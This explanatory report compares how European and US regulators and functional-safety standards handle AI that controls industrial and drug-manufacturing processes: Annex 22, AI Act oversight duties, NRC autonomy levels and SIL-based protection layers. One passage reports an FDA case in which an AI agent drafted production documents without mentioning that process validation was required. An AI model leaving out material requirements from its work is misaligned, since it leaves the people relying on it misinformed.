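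Testing also has to show which inputs drove the model's output. The draft mentions two techniques for this, SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction by averaging the effect of adding it to different combinations of the others. LIME fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single prediction. For a glucose model, this analysis might show whether it relies on the signal from glucose itself or on the fluorescence of the nutrient feed, which could stop tracking glucose if a supplier changes the recipe. Someone has to review these findings before approving the test results, but that reviewer checks the model once and does not see its later actions.

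For predictions and classifications, the draft calls for a confidence score and a threshold, and suggests that a model might return "undecided" when confidence is very low. This works well for a camera that inspects vials, since a person can check the doubtful ones. A controller has no equivalent option, because a valve stays in some position even while the controller is undecided, and that position may be wrong. The draft does not cover what a controller should do in that case.

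Once the model is in use, the plant must monitor its performance and any drift in its inputs. The plant must also assess every change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, and justify any decision not to retest.

### Whether a static model may act alone

Under the draft, a fully tested static model may act in a critical use without human review. The text refers to tasks that a model is meant "to assist or automate", and no clause requires a person to approve such a model's outputs. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* likewise describes procedures for human review "when necessary".

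Clauses 3.3 and 10.5, which deal with human review, apply only when the model gives input to an operator's decision and "the effort to test such model has been diminished". The plant must then describe the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and keep records. Staff may have to review every output, depending on how critical the process is and how much testing the model has had.

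The draft therefore treats human review as a substitute for some of the testing. It rules out certain kinds of model outright but doesn't require a person in every critical decision. However, its examples are all predictions and classifications, such as accepting or rejecting a product. An inspector assessing a learned controller would find little guidance in the text and might well ask for more.

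People who review each output separately can also miss errors that show up only across many outputs. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the seriousness of production incidents. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. Bhandari and the client then compared several months of ratings by site and found that one packaging site never received a rating above medium, although some of its incidents deserved a high one. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile", which the packaging reports lacked. This is one consultant's account of a document tool, but a reviewer could miss a small, constant bias in a controller in the same way.

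### Frozen models and learning models

How long a frozen model stays usable depends on how fast drift makes it less accurate. Suppose a glucose model has a typical error of 0.4 grams per litre when it passes its tests, the plant's limit is 0.6, and testing a new version takes six weeks because it requires three two-week cultures in succession. If the error grows by 0.05 a month, the plant has four months to replace the model, which is long enough. If the error grows by 0.2 a month, the model reaches the limit in one month, before a replacement can be ready. Frozen models therefore suit processes that change slowly enough for a replacement to be tested in time.

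An adaptive model could follow the faster change, but each update produces a model that nobody has tested. Software could rerun a stored test after every update, but this only partly solves the problem because the stored data describe the plant before the change that prompted the update. If the software keeps only the updates that pass, it also gradually selects for models that suit that test set. The draft partly allows for this by requiring a record of how often a plant has used each set of test data.

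Closed loops add another difficulty because the controller helps create the data it learns from. A controller that holds glucose near 6 grams per litre collects almost no new data about what happens at 2. It may also learn to compensate for a fault, such as a slow leak in a feed line. An adaptive model could raise its estimate of the dose the cells need and keep glucose on target while the leak gets worse. With a frozen model, the growing error would at least give staff a reason to investigate.

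Drug makers can take a middle course by retraining a model offline, testing the new version and then releasing it. The draft allows this because it excludes only models that learn "continuously and automatically" during use. IFPMA, the international drug industry federation, suggests in *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026) that regulators could approve a change plan in advance, with performance criteria that each updated algorithm must meet. EMA's earlier paper on process models already allows for frequent updates of this kind. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether software may release an update on its own.

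The exclusion has little effect at present, since IFPMA itself reports that most AI applications in drug manufacturing use locked algorithms. It could become a greater problem for processes that change faster than a plant can retest its models. Even for those processes, supporters of adaptive models have to explain what evidence would remain valid as the model changes.

### Objections and the revision

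The consultation drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) objects that the draft divides uses into critical and non-critical although risk comes in degrees. It recommends building on ICH's three classes of impact or on a graduated scheme like FDA's. It also complains that the draft never defines "direct impact", so cautious companies may apply the full requirements where they aren't needed.

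The missing definition is a serious weakness, and it can also leave models outside the draft's scope. Glucose affects the composition of a protein drug, but several later steps and tests come between the feed pump and the patient. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the pump's effect is indirect and that the draft doesn't apply. That would remove the ban on adaptive models and all the testing requirements, whereas a lenient rating in a graded scheme would move the model down only one tier.

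ISPE also wants manufacturers to be able to use adaptive, probabilistic and generative models in critical applications if they can justify them. LifeFactFuture, a Finnish consortium of researchers and companies, similarly opposes "black and white categorical bans" in *LFF’s Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22*. It warns of a competitive disadvantage against the United States but gives no evidence for this. IFPMA calls the draft's wording very prescriptive and restrictive, and is concerned that other countries may adopt it through PIC/S.

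ISPE proposes that automated monitors alert experts to anomalies, so that staff don't have to check every output. Bhandari's case gives this some support, since a monitor that compared ratings across sites could have found an error that the reviewers missed. But someone would have had to think of making that comparison.

Drapeau gives the most detailed account of why generative models do not fit the draft's controls. A manufacturer that buys a large language model usually cannot inspect the training data, so it cannot prove that the data excluded its test cases. The model's explanation of an answer is also generated output and may not reflect how the model reached that answer. The probabilities it assigns to words do not measure whether a statement is true. The vendor may also change the model without the manufacturer's knowledge. Making the output deterministic would not solve any of these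 problems.

Drapeau nevertheless thinks the ban matters less than the dispute suggests, because a qualified person has to answer for the final decision either way. He would qualify each person to use a specific version of a system for a specific task, and reassess when any of these changes. This makes sense for a specialist who reviews reports, but it helps little with a controller that acts every few minutes, because nobody reviews its output before it reaches the equipment.

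EMA responded to the comments with a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that a main theme of the consultation was that guidance should not categorically prohibit specific technologies. The workshop was to explore whether guardrails (controls that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors) could make a risk-based approach adequate for generative AI.

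Experts presented their views in open session on the first day of the workshop, and the drafting group reviewed those views in private on the second. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry bodies: three to EFPIA, two to PDA and one to ISPE. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators.

The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, its page on the workshop, show that the agency had reopened much of the Annex 22 draft. EMA asked how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, how manufacturers should validate models that adapt, and how much human oversight would still be needed with guardrails in place. It also asked whether some critical decisions are ones for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. If such decisions exist, they would justify a fixed limit on the use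 of AI, based on the decision instead of the type of model.

Pharmaceutical Online reports that Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. GMP Compliance's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that the inspectors' work plan set a target of giving the Commission a final text by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. The exclusions may change before publication.

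### Advice for infrastructure

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners covers operational technology in general, including dams, wastewater plants and power generation. It groups uses of AI by their level in the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial site's equipment and networks.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or reveal deviations |
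| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and screens for one process or line | Finding early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data archives | Predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Improving workflows, detecting threats and analysing plant data, including with language models and AI agents |

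Only the level 1 examples include AI that acts directly on a process. The agencies give no example of a learned supervisory controller at level 2 or 3. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used" for safety decisions.

The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency (the delay before a system responds). Latency is a better reason to leave fast loops to conventional controllers than to add a person, who is usually slower than the software.

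The guidance recommends limiting AI control, not forbidding it, and describes how to supervise AI that does act. Where AI changes the control logic, owners should create points at which a person has to intervene. The agencies name three possible triggers: a safety threshold, the output of an alternative sensor, and a change of state. On a chemical reactor, for example, the AI might have to wait for an operator's approval when the temperature reaches a set value, when a second thermometer disagrees with the first, or when the process moves from heating to reaction. It could adjust the process alone between those points.

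Owners have to choose the triggers carefully. The agencies advise them to compare a system's false positives with how often real faults occur. Suppose a detector checks a process every minute and wrongly reports a fault in 1% of checks, while a real fault occurs once a week. The operator will get about 100 false alarms a week and at most one real one. Operators could easily get used to approving without looking.

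The guidance also calls for thresholds at which a plant reverts to non-AI control, for instance when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety limits. The plant needs working conventional automation or manual control to fall back on, and staff who know how to bypass the AI. A production plant that followed this advice would have a timed feeding programme or a technician ready to take over if its computer overheated, as the computer in the Banner study did. Fallback is less useful if the conventional controller can't handle the conditions the AI has moved the process into, so a plant should also test the handover from those conditions.

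The agencies state that the document imposes no requirements and does not override existing legal duties. An owner who lets AI control a pump without any point at which a person can intervene would therefore not break any rule in the document.

### The quality unit in American drug plants

FDA officials assign decisions to people without requiring them to review every action. *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a January talk by Tina Kiang, who directs the division of regulations and guidance in FDA's Office of Pharmaceutical Quality. Kiang described AI as software that supplies an output and "does not make decisions for anybody". People make the decisions, and the manufacturer's quality control unit controls how the plant uses AI and its output.

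Kiang's position makes more sense as a rule about responsibility than as a literal description of a closed loop, where nobody decides on each dose. The quality unit decides to use the controller, approves its validation and limits, and is responsible for the drug. The position is therefore compatible with control in which nobody reviews each action, provided the unit has real authority over the system.

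In April 2026, FDA for the first time cited a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI in its production duties. According to DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), the company had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master production records, and its quality unit had not adequately reviewed these documents. The company had also distributed drugs without first validating its process. Staff told inspectors they hadn't known validation was required because the AI agent had not mentioned it. FDA cited the rule that makes the quality unit responsible for approving specifications and procedures, and another that requires written process controls.

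The law firm DLA Piper concludes that a person must review all AI-generated outputs and that failure to do so violates FDA's manufacturing rules. That goes too far if "outputs" includes a controller's actions. The case concerned documents, not AI running equipment in a closed loop. A quality unit can read a specification once and the plant can follow it for months, but the glucose controller makes a new decision with every spectrum. The case is still relevant to the instructions a controller follows. A master production record sets out how to make each batch, so if an AI system writes the setpoints and limits in it, the quality unit has to approve them before production begins.

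## Setting duties by legal category and level of autonomy

Draft Annex 22 distinguishes between systems by the type of model they use. Other rules set a system's tier in advance by its purpose or by how much it does without a person. The EU's 2024 AI Act goes by purpose, and its heaviest duties for industrial AI apply to systems it classes as "high-risk". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has outlined a scale of autonomy that runs from no AI to fully autonomous operation.

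### Why fix the tier in advance

FDA's draft leaves a manufacturer room to argue for a low rating, but lawmakers remove much of that room when they fix the tier in advance. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a manufacturer can choose among procedures for proving that a product complies with the law, but has no discretion over the risk class.

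A fixed tier also lets suppliers know their duties before they design anything. An override or a safe way to stop costs much less to include in a new controller than to add to one that already runs a plant. Competitors face the same duties, so none can undercut the others by rating its own product leniently. Unlike FDA's draft, the duties are also legally binding, and a supplier that breaches them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

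An inspector can also see how autonomous a system is, for example whether a technician approves each dose, and this can matter a good deal. Suppose 1% of the glucose controller's 1,600 decisions in a culture are wrong. Without a reviewer, all 16 wrong decisions reach the cells, while a reviewer who catches four in five lets about three through. If reviewers are that good, a system that acts alone needs stronger proof or other safeguards to be equally safe.

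### Two routes into the high-risk class

The AI Act applies to systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A PID controller that applies an engineer's formula ordinarily falls outside the Act, even when it controls a boiler that could explode, so other safety law has to address that danger. An AI system can be classified as high-risk under the Act's list of uses or its list of product laws.

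The list of uses, Annex III, includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. DATUREX's *Recital 55*, a copy of part of the Act's preamble, explains that these components are included because their failure may endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity. The recital also describes them as unnecessary for the infrastructure to function, which suggests that the category covers equipment that guards a process rather than the controller that runs it.

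*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the Commission's draft by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, gives two further conditions. The AI must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and the state must have designated the operator as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same software is outside this category at a waterworks whose operator has not been designated.

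Chemical works, steelworks and drug plants are not on the list. Their process controllers can become high-risk only under Article 6(1). The AI must be a product covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must require a conformity assessment by an outside body. Products covered by these laws include pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, gas appliances and lifts. The Commission treats an add-on or a remote service like AI inside the product, so a supplier can't avoid the high-risk classification by running its controller from the cloud.

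A component can qualify as a safety component if its provider, usually the company that develops and sells the AI, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept both tests and clarified how they fit together. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or automation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Under the Commission's draft, wrong outputs, late outputs and drift all count as failures, and the danger should be more than a theoretical possibility.

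The Commission's draft and McCann FitzGerald's summary give examples from industry.

| AI system | Route | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown | Product | Yes, if the equipment requires outside assessment |
| Monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown | Product | Yes, on the same condition |
| Finds anomalies in grid data to monitor load distribution, stability or shutdown procedures | Infrastructure | Yes, at a critical entity |
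| Forecasts electricity demand while other systems handle safety | Infrastructure | No |
| Predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline whose safety systems work independently | Infrastructure | No |
| Patrols a heating plant and detects problems but cannot intervene | Infrastructure | No |

The European Commission published its draft on 19 May 2026, before the July amendment. The amendment's new rule on dangerous failures applies to "AI systems" in general, not only to those in regulated products. It may therefore cover some infrastructure controllers that the draft would exclude as mere optimisers.

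### A burner and a glucose pump

An AI system that adjusts the mix of fuel and air in an industrial steam boiler to save gas is not intended as a safety component. The Commission concludes that a similar optimiser for household gas appliances still counts as one if the design allows a malfunction to produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Large steam boilers are pressure equipment that requires outside assessment, so the same reasoning would make the industrial optimiser high-risk. An AI system that only schedules the heating is not high-risk, because its failure would leave the building cold or raise the bill.

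The glucose loop in the Banner study also falls outside the high-risk category, although nobody reviews its doses. Drug plants are not on the infrastructure list, and Annex I does not include the EU's medicines law. The bioreactor might count as pressure equipment, but a wrong glucose dose harms the cells in the tank rather than anyone nearby. The AI Act leaves any risk to patients to the drug regulators.

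Other exemptions matter less to plants. AI that serves only cybersecurity is outside the infrastructure category. Article 6(3) exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, for example because the AI performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, though the provider still has to document its reasoning and register the system. Few controllers would qualify for this exemption. McCann FitzGerald says that a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than a supporting task. Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, adds that producing a specific recommendation is not a preparatory task, so even software that only proposes a setpoint would not be exempt on that ground.

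### Article 14, clause by clause

High-risk systems must meet Article 14, on human oversight, which the July amendment left unchanged. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 2 sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in both intended use and foreseeable misuse, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

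Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the plant to carry out, or both. For the boiler, the provider might limit how fast the AI can change the air supply and tell the plant to keep a trained operator on shift.

Paragraph 4 lists what the people responsible for oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies each clause to the hypothetical boiler.

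| Clause | What people must be able to do | At the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know which fuels and loads the training data covered, and receive an alarm if combustion drifts |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Practise on cases in which the AI was wrong |
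| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | See which sensor readings led to a change in the air supply |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Set the air supply by hand |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Press a button that shuts the burner down or hands it to a conventional controller |

None of these clauses requires a person to review each action. Clause 4(d) lets an operator reverse an output, so lawmakers expected some outputs to take effect before an operator intervened. They explicitly required review of each output only in paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Under that paragraph, the user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

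Article 14 permits a human on the loop, but it is harder to reconcile with a control room left empty all night, because someone must be able to monitor the system and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Clause 4(e) is difficult to apply in a process plant, where stopping the AI does not stop the process. If the AI controls the cooling of a reactor that generates its own heat, a stop button that freezes the last command could let the temperature climb. Reaching a safe state might require switching to a different controller, applying full cooling or shutting down the reaction, and the provider has to work out which. The clause does not specify how quickly the operator must be able to stop the AI or reach a safe state.

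### Later dates and a separate path for machinery

These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally applied them from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amendment of July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, still gives 2028 as the expected year of full effect.

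Systems already on the market or in service by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one unit in time can keep selling identical units. It could, for example, sell a boiler controller from 2027 to new plants in the 2030s without the override that Article 14 would require. The amendment's explanation of this rule doesn't mention retraining, so suppliers may well argue that a retrained model still has the same design.

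The amendment also allows the Commission to limit Article 14 and several other requirements for some products where existing product law gives at least equal protection. The Commission has to specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

The amendment moved machinery, which covers many of the robots and mixers in a plant, to a part of Annex I where the AI Act still classifies systems but most of its duties, including Article 14, do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, expects that manufacturers will in principle not have to assess an AI safety component under one law and the complete machine under another.

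The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), already contains duties for controllers with "self-evolving" behaviour, which apply from January 2027. Such a controller must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep this data available for a year. An outside body must also assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning. The term "self-evolving" clearly fits an adaptive model but fits a frozen one less well.

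Ståhl and Romani (2026), officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the new path leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards until 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person, with no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can follow AI Act standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

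Moving machinery explains little of the gap, because the AI Act's duties would also have started on 2 August 2028 if machinery had stayed where it was. A larger danger is that the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker requirements. Ståhl and Romani also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI braking. The July amendment's definition covers it, since the brake is there to prevent injuries and its failure would endanger people.

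### Five levels for nuclear power

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 (NUREG-2261) grades AI mainly by who makes the decision. The last column of its table gives a hypothetical example of AI in the system that pumps water to a plant's steam generators.

| Level | Who decides | Scope | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, AI not used | People or conventional controls | No AI or autonomy | A conventional controller adjusts the flow |
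| 1, insight | A person, with help from a machine | Optimisation, guidance or business tasks that would not affect plant safety, security and control | AI analyses pump efficiency for an annual report |
| 2, collaboration | A person, who checks and carries out the machine's recommendations | Could affect safety, security and control | AI recommends a new flow, and an operator sets it |
| 3, operation | A machine, under human supervision | Could affect safety, security and control | AI changes the flow while an operator watches |
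| 4, fully autonomous | A machine, without reliance on people | Could affect safety, security and control | AI changes the flow and adapts to new conditions alone |

The NRC expects that higher levels of autonomy may need greater regulatory scrutiny because they rely less on human intervention or oversight. It also distinguishes autonomy from automation. An automated system follows rules that people set beforehand, such as a reactor protection system that acts when a measurement passes a fixed limit. An autonomous system's training determines when it acts and what it does.

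Many real controllers fall between these definitions. The glucose loop uses a learned estimate and a fixed rule for the pump, so training affects when it acts but does not fully determine its response. Gu's controller uses a conventional PID formula with learned parameters. A regulator who wanted to set duties by level would first have to decide whether such hybrids count as autonomous.

So far the levels have led to more study than regulation. The NRC calls them notional, and reports in the NUREG series cannot impose legal requirements. The NRC published principles for nuclear AI with Canada and the United Kingdom in September 2024, followed in October by an assessment of gaps in its own regulatory framework. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, considered the current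 regulations fairly flexible, but that the agency was looking at more specific requirements.

The gaps are clearest in guidance that assumes people are present. Nuclear Engineering International cites guides on keeping control-room air clean and radiation low. If a plant ran without operators, these guides might need to focus on protecting the equipment instead. AI may also need extra testing before a plant starts to use it.

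The NRC held further public workshops in September 2025 and September 2026. Its *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* mainly covers how the agency itself will use AI. In late October 2026, the NRC listed a steering committee, the latest workshop and this plan among its accomplishments, but no rule that assigns duties to the levels.

### What a category misses about the plant

Suppose two boilers have the same AI optimiser, which gives a dangerous command about once a year. One has an independent safety trip that fails one time in a hundred, so a dangerous command gets through about once a century. The other has no trip, so one gets through about once a year. Functional-safety standards grade such trips, but a legal category based on the optimiser's purpose would put both boilers in the same class.

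The AI Act has two tests for whether an AI system is a safety component. The first depends on whether a malfunction would endanger anyone in that particular design, so it can distinguish a boiler with independent trips from one without. The second depends on whether the system is intended to serve a safety function, so a system that triggers a pressure shutdown qualifies even if several independent trips back it up. Defenders of the second test can reply that a plant may later remove those trips or let them deteriorate, and that suppliers would have little certainty if the classification changed with every alteration to the wiring.

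The provider usually classifies an AI system before selling it, but plant operators do alter their wiring afterwards. Article 25 of the EU AI Act partly addresses this by giving the provider's duties to an operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary one a new purpose that makes it high-risk. An operator that only disconnects the safety trip backing up a boiler's AI optimiser has arguably done neither, because the software and its purpose are the same and only the consequence of failure has changed. The AI could therefore remain in the wrong class, although other safety law would still apply to the boiler.

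An AI supplier may also be unable to tell from its own product whether the infrastructure category's duties apply, because operators need not disclose that the state has designated them as critical entities. McCann FitzGerald notes that operators can instead demand high-risk compliance in their procurement documents. The designation is useful because an interruption at an essential operator can affect far more people, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a particular pump controller is.

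Lawmakers also cannot entirely stop a company from arguing for a lower tier. A provider defines its system's intended purpose and makes the first assessment, under the supervision of national authorities, so it could market a safety controller as an efficiency tool. The European Commission would not accept a disclaimer in the terms of service if the sales materials promoted the high-risk use, and the failure test depends less on the provider's description. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A company still has room to argue, but less than under a scheme in which it proposes both ratings.

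### What a level misses about the stakes

The NRC's scale partly accounts for stakes, since level 1 covers only AI that would not affect plant safety. Levels 2 to 4 cover all other AI, whether an error would slightly reduce cooling efficiency or threaten the reactor. An AI that adjusts a minor fan within narrow limits could be at level 4, while one that advises operators on cooling the reactor in an emergency would be at level 2. The advisory AI could do far more harm, especially if the operators have no time to check its advice.

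Levels also give companies a reason to add approvals that achieve little. A plant could move a controller from level 3 to level 2 without reducing its risk by having an operator accept every command. The EDPS's advice to presume that such systems are automated would close this loophole, but inspectors would then need to examine how operators behave, so autonomy would no longer be easy to observe.

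Defenders of the scale can answer that the NRC never meant it to be used alone. The agency plans to consider multiple criteria before deciding how closely to regulate each level. US nuclear rules already distinguish equipment that matters to safety from equipment that does not, and the NRC could add an autonomy level to that distinction.

Article 14 combines the two ideas in a similar way. The legal category determines whether the duty of oversight applies, and the system's risk, autonomy and context determine how much oversight it needs. This answers much of the objection to using either label alone, but brings back some of the judgement that a fixed tier was supposed to remove. Oversight must be "commensurate" with those three factors, but the article does not quantify this, so two providers of the same burner controller could reasonably disagree about whether one operator can watch five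 boilers or only one.

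## Letting AI act alone within independently enforced limits

Safety engineers start from what will happen in a plant when its controller is wrong, which a legal category or level of autonomy doesn't show. They assume that any controller, human or automatic, will sometimes make a dangerous mistake, so they install separate, simpler equipment to keep the process safe when it does. If that equipment is reliable enough, nobody has to trust the AI controller or review its actions.

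The case for independently enforced limits is strong because a controller can affect a process only through its outputs. Engineers may be unable to predict what a neural network will do, but they can work out what happens to a vessel if its outlet valve shuts, opens fully or sticks, whatever the cause. They can then prove safety mainly by analyzing and testing the vessel and its safeguards.

### Demands and layers of protection

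Engineers call this discipline functional safety. Its general standard is IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. Manufacturers use it to design and certify safety equipment. Plant owners in the process industry use a related standard, IEC 61511, to combine such equipment into working systems.

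*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains the main ideas using a vessel that separates gas from liquid. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here explosive gas under pressure. If the outlet valve closes by mistake, the pressure rises and the vessel could explode. This creates a demand, which is a situation where a safety function has to act.

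The vessel has two protection layers. A shutdown system, made up of a pressure sensor, a safety computer and a valve, closes the inlet. If the pressure continues to rise, a mechanical relief valve opens and sends gas to a flare. The two layers should be independent, so that a fault in one does not affect the other. Engineers can then multiply the layers' failure probabilities to find how likely both are to fail.

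A team of specialists looks for possible demands by going through the plant section by section in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They combine quantities such as flow and pressure with words such as "more", "less" and "reverse", and ask what could cause each deviation and what effects it would have. The method suits AI controllers fairly well, because the team can study the effects of a closed valve without knowing why the controller closed it.

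IEC 61508 grades each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). The measure depends on how often the function has to act.

| SIL | Probability of failure per demand, with less than one demand a year | Dangerous failures per hour, with more frequent or continuous demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
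| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A higher SIL also brings stricter requirements for hardware, software, procedures and design tools, because the calculated probability leaves out some kinds of failure, such as certain design errors. According to Lundteigen, some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate a function that reliable, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

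### A worked example

Suppose an AI controller operates the vessel's outlet valve and causes a dangerous rise in pressure 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. The relief valve fails once in 100 demands. The owner will tolerate an explosion at most 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years, a figure that Lundteigen gives as typical for individual hazardous events on offshore oil and gas installations. If P is the probability that the shutdown system fails on demand, the owner needs

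0.05 × P × 0.01 ≤ 0.00001, so P ≤ 0.02.

The shutdown system must fail on no more than 2% of demands, which puts it in SIL 1. If the controller errs ten times as often, the limit falls to 0.2%, and the owner needs a SIL 2 system. A plant with a worse controller can therefore be as safe as one with a better controller if the owner pays for a more reliable shutdown system.

The protection layers also reduce how much the owner has to prove about the AI. By the same rule as for test batches, a controller that runs for T years without a dangerous excursion could still have a rate of about 3/T a year. Without any layers, the owner would have to show a rate of 0.00001 a year, which would take 300,000 years of operation. If the layers make a rate of 0.05 acceptable, showing it takes 60 years of operation, which 20 similar plants could complete in three years. A rate of 0.5 takes six years. This is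 the best argument for the approach, since no practical amount of testing could justify relying on the controller alone.

A figure of 0.05 may still be too optimistic for an ordinary controller. The calculation above is a simple form of layer of protection analysis, in which engineers multiply the frequency of each initiating event by the failure probabilities of the layers that could stop it. When an ordinary control system is one of those layers, Lundteigen allows it a failure probability no lower than 10%, because a lower one would treat it as being as reliable as a safety function. By the same reasoning, engineers should not assume that an ordinary controller has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.09 a year. At that rate, the shutdown system must fail on no more than 1.1% of demands, which is only just within SIL 1.

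A full analysis also adds up every cause of the same accident. In Lundteigen's example, dangerous overpressure would occur about once in 833 years with the existing layers of protection, against a target of once in 10,000. Adding a shutdown function with a 5% failure probability reduced this to once in 16,667 years. If a stuck valve or a blocked pipe can also burst the vessel, accidents caused by the AI controller can make up only part of the tolerable rate, and the shutdown system must be more reliable than the simple calculation would require.

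### AI inside the safety system

The argument depends on engineers knowing their protection layers well, so the standards are much more cautious about AI in those layers than in the controller. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. Lundteigen goes further, saying that this edition does not permit AI, partly because engineers cannot check a learned system for design faults as they would ordinary software.

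Many engineers once had similar doubts about programmable controllers, which reached industry in the 1980s. Electrical relays were easier to understand than software, which could hide a fault for years and was easy to change. IEC 61508 came out of the effort to use programmable equipment safely. AI may follow the same course, though an engineer can learn far less from a network's weights than from reading a conventional program line by line.

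ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on how AI might fit into functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Its example classification has two scales. One is the AI's role in relation to a safety function, and the last column applies that scale to the pressure vessel.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Hypothetical example |
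|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network decides when to close the inlet |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network looks for faults in the shutdown system's sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | AI helps write the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | AI helps write the sensor's diagnostic software |
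| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A controller's errors change how often the pressure gets too high |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | AI on a separate computer forecasts energy use |

The other scale rates technology by how well engineers can assure its safety. They can develop and review class I technology using existing functional-safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, such as extra testing. For class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report appeared. A single system may contain technology from several classes. For example, the software library that runs a neural network may be class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

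At levels A1 to C, TR 5469 allows only models that finish learning before use and offers no solution for class III technology. At level D, technology of any class can qualify, and the model may keep learning in operation.

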